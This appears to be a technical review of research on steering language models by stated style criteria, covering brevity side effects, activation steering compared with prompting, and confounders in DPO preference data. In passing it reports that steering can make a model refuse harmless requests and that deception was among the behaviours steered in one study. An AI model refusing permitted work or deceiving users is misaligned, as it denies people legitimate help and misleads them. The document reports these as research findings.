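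Some qualities, such as formality and long words, are linked only because they usually occur together in ordinary writing. One request asked for a Reddit post to become more formal but easier to read. The untrained model raised the average from 1.1 to 1.7 syllables per word, which adds 7.1 grades to the Flesch-Kincaid reading level. The trained model used 1.4 syllables per word but cut the average sentence from 22.5 to 12.5 words. The longer words added 3.5 grades and the shorter sentences removed 3.9. The post became more formal without becoming harder to read, so the increase in difficulty was avoidable.

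A model may also infer more than the request contains. When asked for an easier text, it may write as if the reader were a child and make the tone more playful. A more precise prompt should help, but it can't remove an overlap in the definitions. Orthogonality stayed high when the prompt said to change nothing else, so these extra inferences probably don't explain most of the error in the main test.

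Chang and colleagues also checked whether the correlations in the rewrites came from the original texts. After they accounted for the original text and the request, many of the correlations in Llama 3.1 8B's rewrites had the opposite sign to those in the originals. This small check suggests that the model adds correlations of its own, but it doesn't show where the model learned them.

### One-word style prompts

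No accepted formula measures style criteria such as "friendly" or "expert", so a study of their side effects has to rely on a judge. In *A Concise Agent is Less Expert*, Cho, Yuan and colleagues (2026) surveyed 127 papers on chat agents and found that 52% of the 342 agents used only one style word. They put each of 12 common style words into the prompt "Please be … in your response". GPT-5-mini, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3 8B replied to the opening messages of 200 conversations, with and without the style request. Qwen3-8B then judged which reply had more of each of the 12 qualities.

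Steering by one criterion generally increased the named quality, but it changed other qualities too. Replies steered to be "concise" won only 25.6% of comparisons on expertise and 23.2% on helpfulness, where 50% would mean no effect. Steering by "efficient" also made most replies shorter, but its win rates were higher, at 37.8% on expertise and 33.8% on helpfulness.

These results mix the side effects of steering the writer with the judge's tendency to confuse one quality with another, since the judge may take length as a sign of expertise. The prompts for "detailed", "outgoing" and "expert" all made replies longer, which fits this explanation. The milder effect of "efficient" suggests that length doesn't explain all of the results, but the win rates on length don't show how much shorter each kind of reply was.

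Cho and colleagues then tried to fix five side effects by asking for both qualities, as in "Please be concise and expert". The table shows win rates against the neutral reply.

| Style word and the quality it lowered | Style word's own quality: alone → both named | Lowered quality: alone → both named |
|---|---|---|
| Concise, expert (Llama 3) | 81.2% → 48.2% | 28.1% → 70.9% |
| Efficient, helpful (Llama 3) | 53.2% → 39.4% | 29.1% → 94.5% |
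| Curious, empathetic (Llama 3) | 82.2% → 93.4% | 43.8% → 87.8% |
| Engaging, impartial (Qwen3) | 98.2% → 99.0% | 30.4% → 48.4% |
| Polite, efficient (Qwen3) | 69.7% → 98.3% | 44.0% → 64.1% |

In the first row, adding "expert" cancelled the effect of "concise". Prompting for "expert" alone gave almost the same result, with 47.9% on conciseness and 70.9% on expertise. In the last three rows, both qualities improved. Adding a second criterion is therefore a reasonable fix when the two qualities are compatible. The two failures involved the style words that shorten replies.

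### What brevity costs

All three causes can make a shorter answer less complete. A strict word limit forces some loss, as when the pancake answer is cut to ten words. Short answers in ordinary writing also tend to leave out caveats, so a model steered toward brevity may leave them out too. And if the model interprets "concise" as one sentence, it may cut advice the cook wanted.

The same instruction affects models differently. In *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026), brevity instructions cut the median response length of large models by 60%, from 197 to 78 tokens, but shortened small models' responses by only 15%. A prompt that works well for one model may therefore shorten another's responses too much.

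An instruction to be brief can reduce the quality of a model's work as well as the amount of explanation. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a length limit the company added to its programming assistant on April 16, 2026. The limit was 25 words for text between tool calls, such as reading a file or running a program, and 100 words for final responses unless the task needed more detail. Several weeks of internal tests had found no loss. After users complained about quality, Anthropic ran a broader set of evaluations with individual lines of the prompt removed. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and the company withdrew the limit on April 20.

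Only the limit on final responses had an exception for difficult tasks. Anthropic says that Opus 4.7's wordiness makes it smarter on hard problems, so the shorter notes may have removed useful working steps. Anthropic does not report testing this explanation.

Exceptions in an instruction's wording can protect accuracy but make the text longer. *CRISP* (2026) used different conciseness instructions to produce the short reasoning that Qwen3-8B then learned to imitate. One instruction told the model to put correctness before brevity. Dropping that caveat nearly doubled the reduction in length on MATH-500, a set of math problems, to 57.4%, and lowered accuracy by 0.1 percentage points. On harder problems from the AIME competition, the text became 36.5% shorter and accuracy fell by 2.7 points.

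These scores show whether the answer was still right but not what information the reader lost. To measure that, researchers can list the factual claims in a normal response and count how many also appear in a restricted one. *One Token Away from Collapse* (2026) did this with GPT-4o for 192 response pairs and found that responses written under its constraints kept an average of 49.8% of the claims. The same count would suit brevity prompts because a response gets no extra credit for repeating a claim. But it treats all claims alike, so dropping the pancake answer's irrelevant paragraph on types of pan would count as a loss.

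"Complete" can also just mean that a response doesn't stop halfway. *Say Less, Mean Better* (2026) combined a brevity instruction with software that decides when a response may end. This reduced tokens by 47.6%, and none of the 990 responses broke off early. A judge rated them more complete than ordinary responses cut to a similar length, although they kept less of the original content.

Brevity may appear to improve other qualities only because a short answer has fewer places for mistakes. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) compared three prompts on 50 questions that a model answered from supplied documents, and measured the share of claims that the documents supported.

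| Prompt | Raw score | Adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|
| One short sentence | 0.823 | 0.714 |
| No guidance on length | 0.862 | 0.791 |
| Detailed answer | 0.644 | 0.824 |

After the adjustment, the detailed answers rank first instead of last. Neither column shows which prompt makes a model more careful. The prompts were designed to change length, so probably few of the short answers were close enough in length to the detailed ones to compare directly.

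### Prompts compared with activation steering

Activation steering changes a model's internal calculations while it writes. At each layer, the model represents the text so far as lists of numbers called activations. A simple method, DiffMean, averages the activations for texts with a quality and for texts without it, then takes the difference v. During writing, the software replaces an activation h with

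h′ = h + αv

where α sets the strength. A plain prompt has no such setting, although the decoding methods described earlier add one.

*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) introduced SteerScope, a test suite that compares 23 steering methods on the 2- and 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 models. For each of up to 500 concepts, GPT-4o-mini graded from 0 to 2 how clearly responses expressed it. Eleven other measures covered side effects, including changes in fluency, relevance to the request, math, general knowledge, social bias and refusals. Yang and colleagues rescaled the losses and averaged them with equal weights, so a result of 0.10 means an average loss of ten percentage points.

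Some activation methods expressed the concept more strongly than the main prompting method, but every one that did, at either model size, also had larger average side effects. One of them, A-PSR, learns a direction and adjusts the steering strength for each token. On the larger model, it raised the expression score by 1.30 points, with an average side effect of 0.12. For most methods with adjustable strength, increasing the strength increased both the effect and the damage.

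In the main prompting method, a language model writes a short steering text for each concept. Yang and colleagues also tested a fixed instruction that names the concept, which is closer to an ordinary criterion prompt. The table gives results for 50 concepts on the smaller model, with English requests. Changes are in points on scales from 0 to 2.

| Method | Gain in concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
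|---|---|---|---|
| Steering text written for the concept | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Fixed instruction | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| A-PSR | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 |
| DiffMean | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 |

The specially written text had a stronger effect than the fixed instruction and reduced relevance less, so the wording of a prompt matters even when the concept stays the same. With requests in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish, both prompts still worked, but the average loss of relevance grew to 0.20 and 0.45.

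The average of eleven measures can hide damage. If steering makes a model refuse more of everything, its resistance to harmful requests improves while its answers to harmless ones get worse, and the two changes can cancel out. The suite also barely measures tone, length or friendliness, because most of its side-effect measures concern abilities and safety. Its result supports prompting as a default for these two small models from 2024, but it doesn't show that prompts change only the stated criterion.

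Prompting has the clearest advantage over activation steering when the target behavior requires knowledge. *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025) compared the two methods on 50 behaviors in Llama 3.1 8B. GPT-4.1 scored each response from 0 to 100 on how well it showed the behavior.

| Kind of behavior | Prompting | Activation steering |
|---|---|---|
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 89.1 | 51.4 |
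| Character types, such as pirates | 88.7 | 67.1 |
| Personality traits, such as extraversion | 87.9 | 90.8 |
| Misbehavior, such as deception | 69.4 | 71.3 |

Bas and Novak suggest that adding a direction can shift a general disposition but can't supply the facts needed to imitate a particular person. For personality traits, which most resemble the criteria in this report, the two methods scored about the same on the trait itself.

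The side effects were much larger with activation steering than with prompting. Average relevance was 44.0, compared with 78.6 for prompted Llama and 82.4 for a prompted GPT-4 model. Coherence was 49.3, compared with about 88 for the prompted models. The gaps may be smaller at a well-chosen steering strength, because Bas and Novak averaged over all trials at strengths from 1 to 20, and relevance and coherence fell towards zero at the strongest settings. They also changed only one layer of one small model, and another layer might have suited some behaviors better.

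## Building pairs that differ mainly in the criterion

Steering by one criterion usually changes other qualities too, so two responses written to differ in conciseness will differ in other ways as well. A judge may still label such a pair correctly. The short pancake answer really is the more concise one. But DPO does not record why it won. For this pair, each training step moves the model in the direction

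β · (1 − σ(gap)) · [∇ log π(short answer) − ∇ log π(long answer)]

where gap is the current difference between the scores that the model implies for the two answers, and ∇ stands for the parameter change that makes a text more probable. The step raises the probability of the whole short answer and lowers that of the whole long one, including its advice to wipe the pan. The model may learn to be brief, to leave out instructions, or to stop mentioning oil. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Criterion-Activated Preference Synthesis*, call this attribution ambiguity.

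### How confounders get into DPO

Suppose 80% of the chosen responses in a conciseness data set have a plain layout, compared with 30% of the rejected ones. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, give a formula for how often one such feature predicts the winner:

accuracy = ½ + ½ · |p_chosen − p_rejected|

In this example the formula gives 75%, so a model could fit most of the labels without learning anything about conciseness. The formula assumes that one fixed source writes every chosen response and another writes every rejected one. Curci and colleagues apply it to a larger and a smaller model, but it applies equally well to two contrasting prompts, as in *RLCD*.

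Experiments by Curci and colleagues suggest that the problem is serious. Training a one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model on responses from many models, ranked by a judge, raised its average score on four benchmarks by 4.80 points. When a larger model wrote all the chosen responses and a smaller one wrote all the rejected responses, the average fell by 0.14 points across the model pairs they tried. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using many models, because only the data from many models was ranked by a judge. But using more models without a judge still recovered part of the loss for most of the models they trained.

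Collecting more pairs from the same source doesn't help. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) explain why in *Selective Tie Learning*, using a simplified model that describes each response by a fixed list of features. A confounder can gain weight because its average differs between chosen and rejected responses, as layout does above. Even if the averages are equal, a confounder that rises and falls with the named quality from pair to pair can gain some of the weight that should go to that quality. Both effects depend on how the pairs were produced, so they persist in a data set ten times as large.

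One remedy is to add ties, pairs that are equal in the named quality but differ in a confounder, with the winner drawn at random. For conciseness, a tie could be the short pancake answer with and without bold type. This turns the edits of a perturbation test into training data. A tie's push on the model is proportional to tanh(m/2), where m is the gap the model currently sets between the two versions. That gives 0 for no gap, 0.46 for a gap of 1 and 0.96 for a gap of 4. One of Moya and colleagues' selection rules therefore picks the ties with the largest gaps, and it needs fewer ties than random selection for a similar benefit. But someone has to know the confounder before they can make the edit.

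In *Style-Debiased DPO*, Yamamoto and Kawahara (2026) trained a model to recall facts from documents, using a reference answer as the chosen response and the model's own answer as the rejected one. In about two thirds of the pairs, the model's answer was also factually correct and differed from the reference only in style. Plain DPO lowered the probability of these correct answers and did not improve accuracy.

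Yamamoto and Kawahara's solution is to reverse the label on the style-only pairs and give each a weight of p / (1 − p), where p is the share of pairs with a real factual difference. With p = ⅓, the weight is ½. One third of the data then pushes towards the reference style at full strength and two thirds push away from it at half strength, so the effects cancel. Accuracy improved after this change. They prove the cancellation only for the start of training, and it assumes that the difference in style is the same in every pair.

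### The same pair under two criteria

Another approach leaves both responses unchanged and changes the criterion so that the other response wins. Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024) used this approach to build the Reasonable Preference Reversal data in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*. In one item, a user wants an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. Response A mentions vitamin C and the origin of Hawaiian pizza, while response B covers sales and supply chains. A wins if the criterion is verified nutritional and historical facts, and B wins if it is the economic impact on the food industry.

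The reversal reduces any preference a reward model has for one response regardless of the criterion. Suppose the model gives response A a general advantage of 1 point, and each criterion adds 2 points to the response it favors. The correct response then leads by 3 points under the nutrition criterion and by 1 under the economic one. In Bradley-Terry training, the first label raises the general advantage with a strength of 0.05, and the second lowers it with a strength of 0.27. The advantage shrinks until the two effects are equal, which in this example happens at zero.

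Reversal data only work if the criterion is part of the model's input. Without it, a pair's two labels contradict each other and the pair becomes a tie. The data therefore suit a reward model that takes the criterion as input, or a writing model that has the criterion in its prompt.

Pitis and colleagues made the data in five steps:

1. They took prompts from UltraFeedback, a public collection of preference data, and removed those with an explicitly correct answer, which left 42,000.
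2. For each prompt, GPT-4 Turbo received six of 40 categories, such as factual accuracy or humor, and wrote two specific criteria from different categories.
3. GPT-4 Turbo then wrote one response to win under each criterion. It gave each response a further quality of its own, so that the two would seem to come from different models.
4. A strict checking prompt rejected items unless both preferences were clear, both criteria were reasonable and both responses were good. About 32,000 items remained.
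5. GPT-4 Turbo wrote a short scenario for each criterion that implied it without stating it. Another check removed any item in which either scenario failed.

This left 10,167 pairs for training and 1,000 for testing, and no prompt appeared in both sets. Pitis and colleagues judged 100 items with criteria and 100 with scenarios without seeing the labels. They agreed with 97% of the labels for criteria and 95% for scenarios.

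The table shows how often several models picked the response that the label favored.

| Model | No criterion | With the criterion | With the scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B reward model, before training | 51.0% | 86.7% | 74.9% |
| The same model, after training | 51.1% | 98.5% | 96.2% |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 51.6% | 92.5% | 81.1% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50.2% | 90.1% | 74.8% |

The first column is close to 50% by design, so the other two columns measure only how well a model uses the criterion. GPT-4 Turbo's results probably understate its ability, because it gave each response a whole-number score and Pitis and colleagues broke ties at random.

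The items are also easy, as Pitis and colleagues acknowledge. In the pizza example, response A contains the phrase "From a nutritional standpoint", so matching words would be enough to link it to its criterion. The data provide little evidence about brevity, because the instructions ruled out direct opposites and superficial criteria such as "level of detail". The pancake pair contrasts conciseness with depth, which is very close to the instructions' example of what to avoid.

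Tests on other material are more informative. Multifaceted Bench, which Pitis and colleagues did not train on, also has pairs that a judge can't decide without a stated context. The Mistral model's accuracy there rose from 67.9% to 78.7%. A version trained on 40,000 ordinary examples with criteria scored only 64.1%, which suggests that reversal helped in a way the ordinary examples did not. On Preference Bench, accuracy after training was 91.9% with the criterion and 91.3% without it, so a judge can do well on that benchmark while ignoring the criterion.

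The trained model still did not follow every criterion. Pitis and colleagues told it that they were looking for bad examples and that poor responses should score higher. A model that followed this instruction would nearly always disagree with people's choices in Chatbot Arena, a collection of votes on chat responses. The model agreed with those choices 64.8% of the time before training and 51.8% afterwards. Llama 3 70B Instruct followed the instruction better, agreeing with them 35.2% of the time.

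For training, Pitis and colleagues randomly drew one of the two criteria and one of the two scenarios for each pair, so both labels could favor the same response. This weakens the balancing effect, because general preferences then cancel across the data set but not always within a pair. Even perfect balance would not remove confounders tied to a criterion, such as length when every response written to be formal is also longer.

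### Later reward models that read a criterion

Reward models that follow a stated criterion have since become a line of research. *RewardAnything* (2025) scores a response based on a principle and a request, and its benchmark tests whether a model adapts its evaluation to the principle. In *RLBFF*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) report that RewardAnything was trained using 200 hand-picked criteria with labels from several language models. To get criteria from people instead, they started with written human comments on the two responses in each of 40,821 samples. DeepSeek-V3 turned the comments into yes-or-no judgments, such as "includes inline comments: no".

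They kept a principle only if every other annotator had mentioned something similar. This reduced 1.2 million judgments to about 100,000, covering 1,414 distinct principles. They also dropped "helpfulness", because in these comments it referred to overall quality. Three volunteers checked 126 samples, and their majority view matched the extracted judgment 88.9% of the time. A user can name the principle the finished reward model should apply.

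However, these data don't contain deliberate reversals. People who praise a response for accuracy may often praise its clarity too, and a model can partly fit both judgments using one general impression of the response. The accompanying test, PrincipleBench, has 487 pairs in which one response fulfills a principle and the other does not. Its principles concern faults such as incorrect information, repetition and missing requirements, so a judge of overall quality would probably get many of the pairs right.

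*Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) uses reversal to test models that infer a user's taste from earlier choices. The researchers swap the chosen and rejected labels in some of the earlier examples but leave the new request and its two responses unchanged. They then count how often a model that picked the correct response before the swap picks the other one after it.

### Scoring every response twice

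*Criterion-Activated Preference Synthesis* describes a method for ordinary DPO, in which the writing model never receives the criterion. Wang, Lu and colleagues start from a criterion, such as "cite primary sources", and have a model write requests for which it might matter. Several models then write 20 responses to each request. DeepSeek-V3.2 gives every response two scores from 1 to 10, in separate calls. The first score is for how well the response satisfies the criterion, which is stated in the prompt. The second, called the blind score, is for overall quality, and its prompt leaves the criterion out. Each score is the median of three attempts.

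The next step is to drop requests for which the criterion makes no useful difference. Responses with a criterion score above 7 form one group and those below 7 the other, with at least two in each. The test is Cohen's d, a common measure of effect size, applied to the blind scores:

d = (mean blind score of the satisfying group − mean blind score of the violating group) / s

where s is the pooled standard deviation within the groups. If the satisfying responses have blind scores of 9, 8 and 7 and the others have 8, 7 and 6, the means differ by 1 and s is 1, so d = 1. The method keeps requests with d between 0.5 and 2. The upper limit removes trivial contrasts, such as an answer in the wrong language. It also removes flukes like 7, 7, 7 against 6, 6, 6, where s is zero and d is infinite.

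The remaining filter applies to each pair of one satisfying and one violating response. Write Δ_A for the gap between their criterion scores and Δ_B for the gap between their blind scores. The attribution ratio is

AR = Δ_A / max(Δ_A, Δ_B)

apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A pair needs a ratio of at least 0.6 and a blind gap between 1 and 5, and the chosen response needs a blind score of at least 6. Here are three invented pairs:

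| Δ_A | Δ_B | Ratio | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 5/5 = 1 | Kept, if the chosen response has a blind score of at least 6 |
| 3 | 6 | 3/6 = 0.5 | Excluded, because the ratio is below 0.6 and the blind gap is above 5 |
| 5 | −1 | 5/5 = 1 | Excluded, because the blind score favors the other response |

The third pair could be a concise response and a wordy one that the blind judge scores slightly higher. Its ratio is perfect, and only the rule about the blind gap removes it.

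The method ranks the pairs that pass by AR · Δ_B and keeps at most five for each request. This product simplifies to the smaller of Δ_A and Δ_B, so it does not balance purity against strength. For example, a pair with gaps of 5 and 5 ranks above one with gaps of 8 and 2. Among the pairs that pass, the ranking can favor those with a large difference in general quality, which leaves the most room for confounders.

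The filtering is expensive. For medical criteria, producing roughly 2,000 pairs took about 5.4 million judge calls and cost an estimated $1,600 to $1,900 in total. That is 80 to 95 cents per pair, close to Lambert's estimate of a dollar or more for a human label.

### Results and ablations

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B separately on 20,000 general pairs, 2,000 medical pairs and 6,000 pairs based on Chinese statutes. They compared the results with those from DPO on 35,000 human-labeled pairs from HelpSteer3, a general preference collection.

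| Test | Before training | HelpSteer3 pairs | Criterion-based pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFBench (following precise instructions) | 25.67 | 32.33 | 35.00 |
| AlpacaEval | 57.00 | 66.51 | 68.59 |
| Creative Writing v3 | 59.00 | 58.96 | 74.53 |
| HealthBench | 41.53 | 45.19 | 45.30 |
| PLawBench (legal practice) | 41.29 | 44.94 | 47.89 |
| MSLR (legal reasoning) | 55.58 | 45.03 | 61.62 |

Qwen3-14B also did best on all of these tests with the new pairs. But the requests and responses in these pairs differ from those in HelpSteer3, so the comparison can't show that clearer attribution caused the gains. The ablations come closer to isolating the cause, because they use pairs selected in different ways from one pool of responses.

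| How the pairs were chosen | IFBench | PLawBench |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 29.67 | 33.39 |
| By blind score only | 31.67 | 42.49 |
| By criterion score only | 31.00 | 44.10 |
| Full method | 35.00 | 47.89 |
| Full method without the ranking | 33.00 | 46.95 |
| Also without the attribution ratio | 31.33 | 46.65 |
| Also without the effect-size test | 28.67 | 46.21 |

Using both scores together worked better than using either alone, and each removal lowered results on both tests. After all three removals, the model kept 4.9 of its 6.6 points of improvement on PLawBench but only 3.0 of 9.3 on IFBench. Most of the PLawBench gain therefore came from something other than these filters.

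All these results come from single training runs. The IFBench scores are consistent with a 300-question test, so each step in the lower half of the table amounts to between five and eight questions. A different random seed could easily change a few of those answers. On HealthBench, adding the ratio filter raised the score from 44.62 to between 45.30 and 45.50, and a stricter cut-off made no clear difference. Wang and colleagues write that high-ratio pairs consistently do better than low-ratio pairs for the same amount of data, but their published tables don't include this comparison.

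Another experiment held the source of the criteria fixed. The method produced 6,500 pairs from 5,000 HelpSteer3 criteria. Training on these pairs gave a score of 32.33 on IFBench, compared with 31.33 for 10,000 original pairs. The difference amounts to three questions, and Wang and colleagues call the improvement in data efficiency moderate.

### Whether the ratio identifies the criterion

The ratio is about 1 whenever the criterion gap is at least as large as the blind gap, so gaps of 3 and 2 get the same ratio as gaps of 8 and 2. More importantly, the ratio doesn't measure what caused the blind gap. If the chosen response cites its sources and is also far more accurate, both gaps can be 5 and the ratio 1, even though the accuracy may account for the whole blind gap.

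In one published example, the user asks for several ways to say "thank you for your help", and the criterion asks for multiple varied alternatives. The chosen response has about twice as many phrases as the rejected one, with gaps of 4 and 1. The ratio is 1, but a model trained on this pair with DPO could learn to write longer lists instead of more varied ones.

The criterion gap can also be larger because the criterion contains information that the blind judge lacks. In the medical example, the criterion states that the answer must be omega-3 fatty acids. A response that recommends fenofibrate instead gets 1 out of 10 from the judge with this answer key and 6 from the blind judge, which apparently missed the error. The ratio of 1 reflects that missed error and doesn't show that the responses are otherwise alike. The correct response is also more than 50% longer.

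A halo effect would make the ratio even less reliable. Suppose a pair has a real criterion gap of 2 and a blind gap of 5, for a ratio of 0.4. If the judge's general impression adds 2 points to the criterion gap, the ratio becomes 0.8 and the pair passes. Separate prompts don't prevent this, because the same model gives both scores and may score the same fluent response higher each time.

Wang and colleagues tested this partly by having three other models repeat the blind scoring of 50 pairs. The resulting rankings by ratio correlated with the original at 0.83 to 0.84, and the preferred response changed in 2% to 8% of pairs. Wang and colleagues say this doesn't establish independence. The test also didn't check the criterion scores, which all still came from DeepSeek-V3.2.

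The method is most limited in which criteria it can teach. It drops a request unless the criterion raises the blind score by at least half a standard deviation. Most models preferred the long pancake answer overall, so a blind judge would probably reject the pair that favors the short one. Pairs that favor an unfriendly or very simple style would often fail for the same reason. The remaining pairs are those in which the criterion and general quality agree. Reversal data contain the missing cases, where the two conflict, but plain DPO can't use them without the criterion in the prompt.
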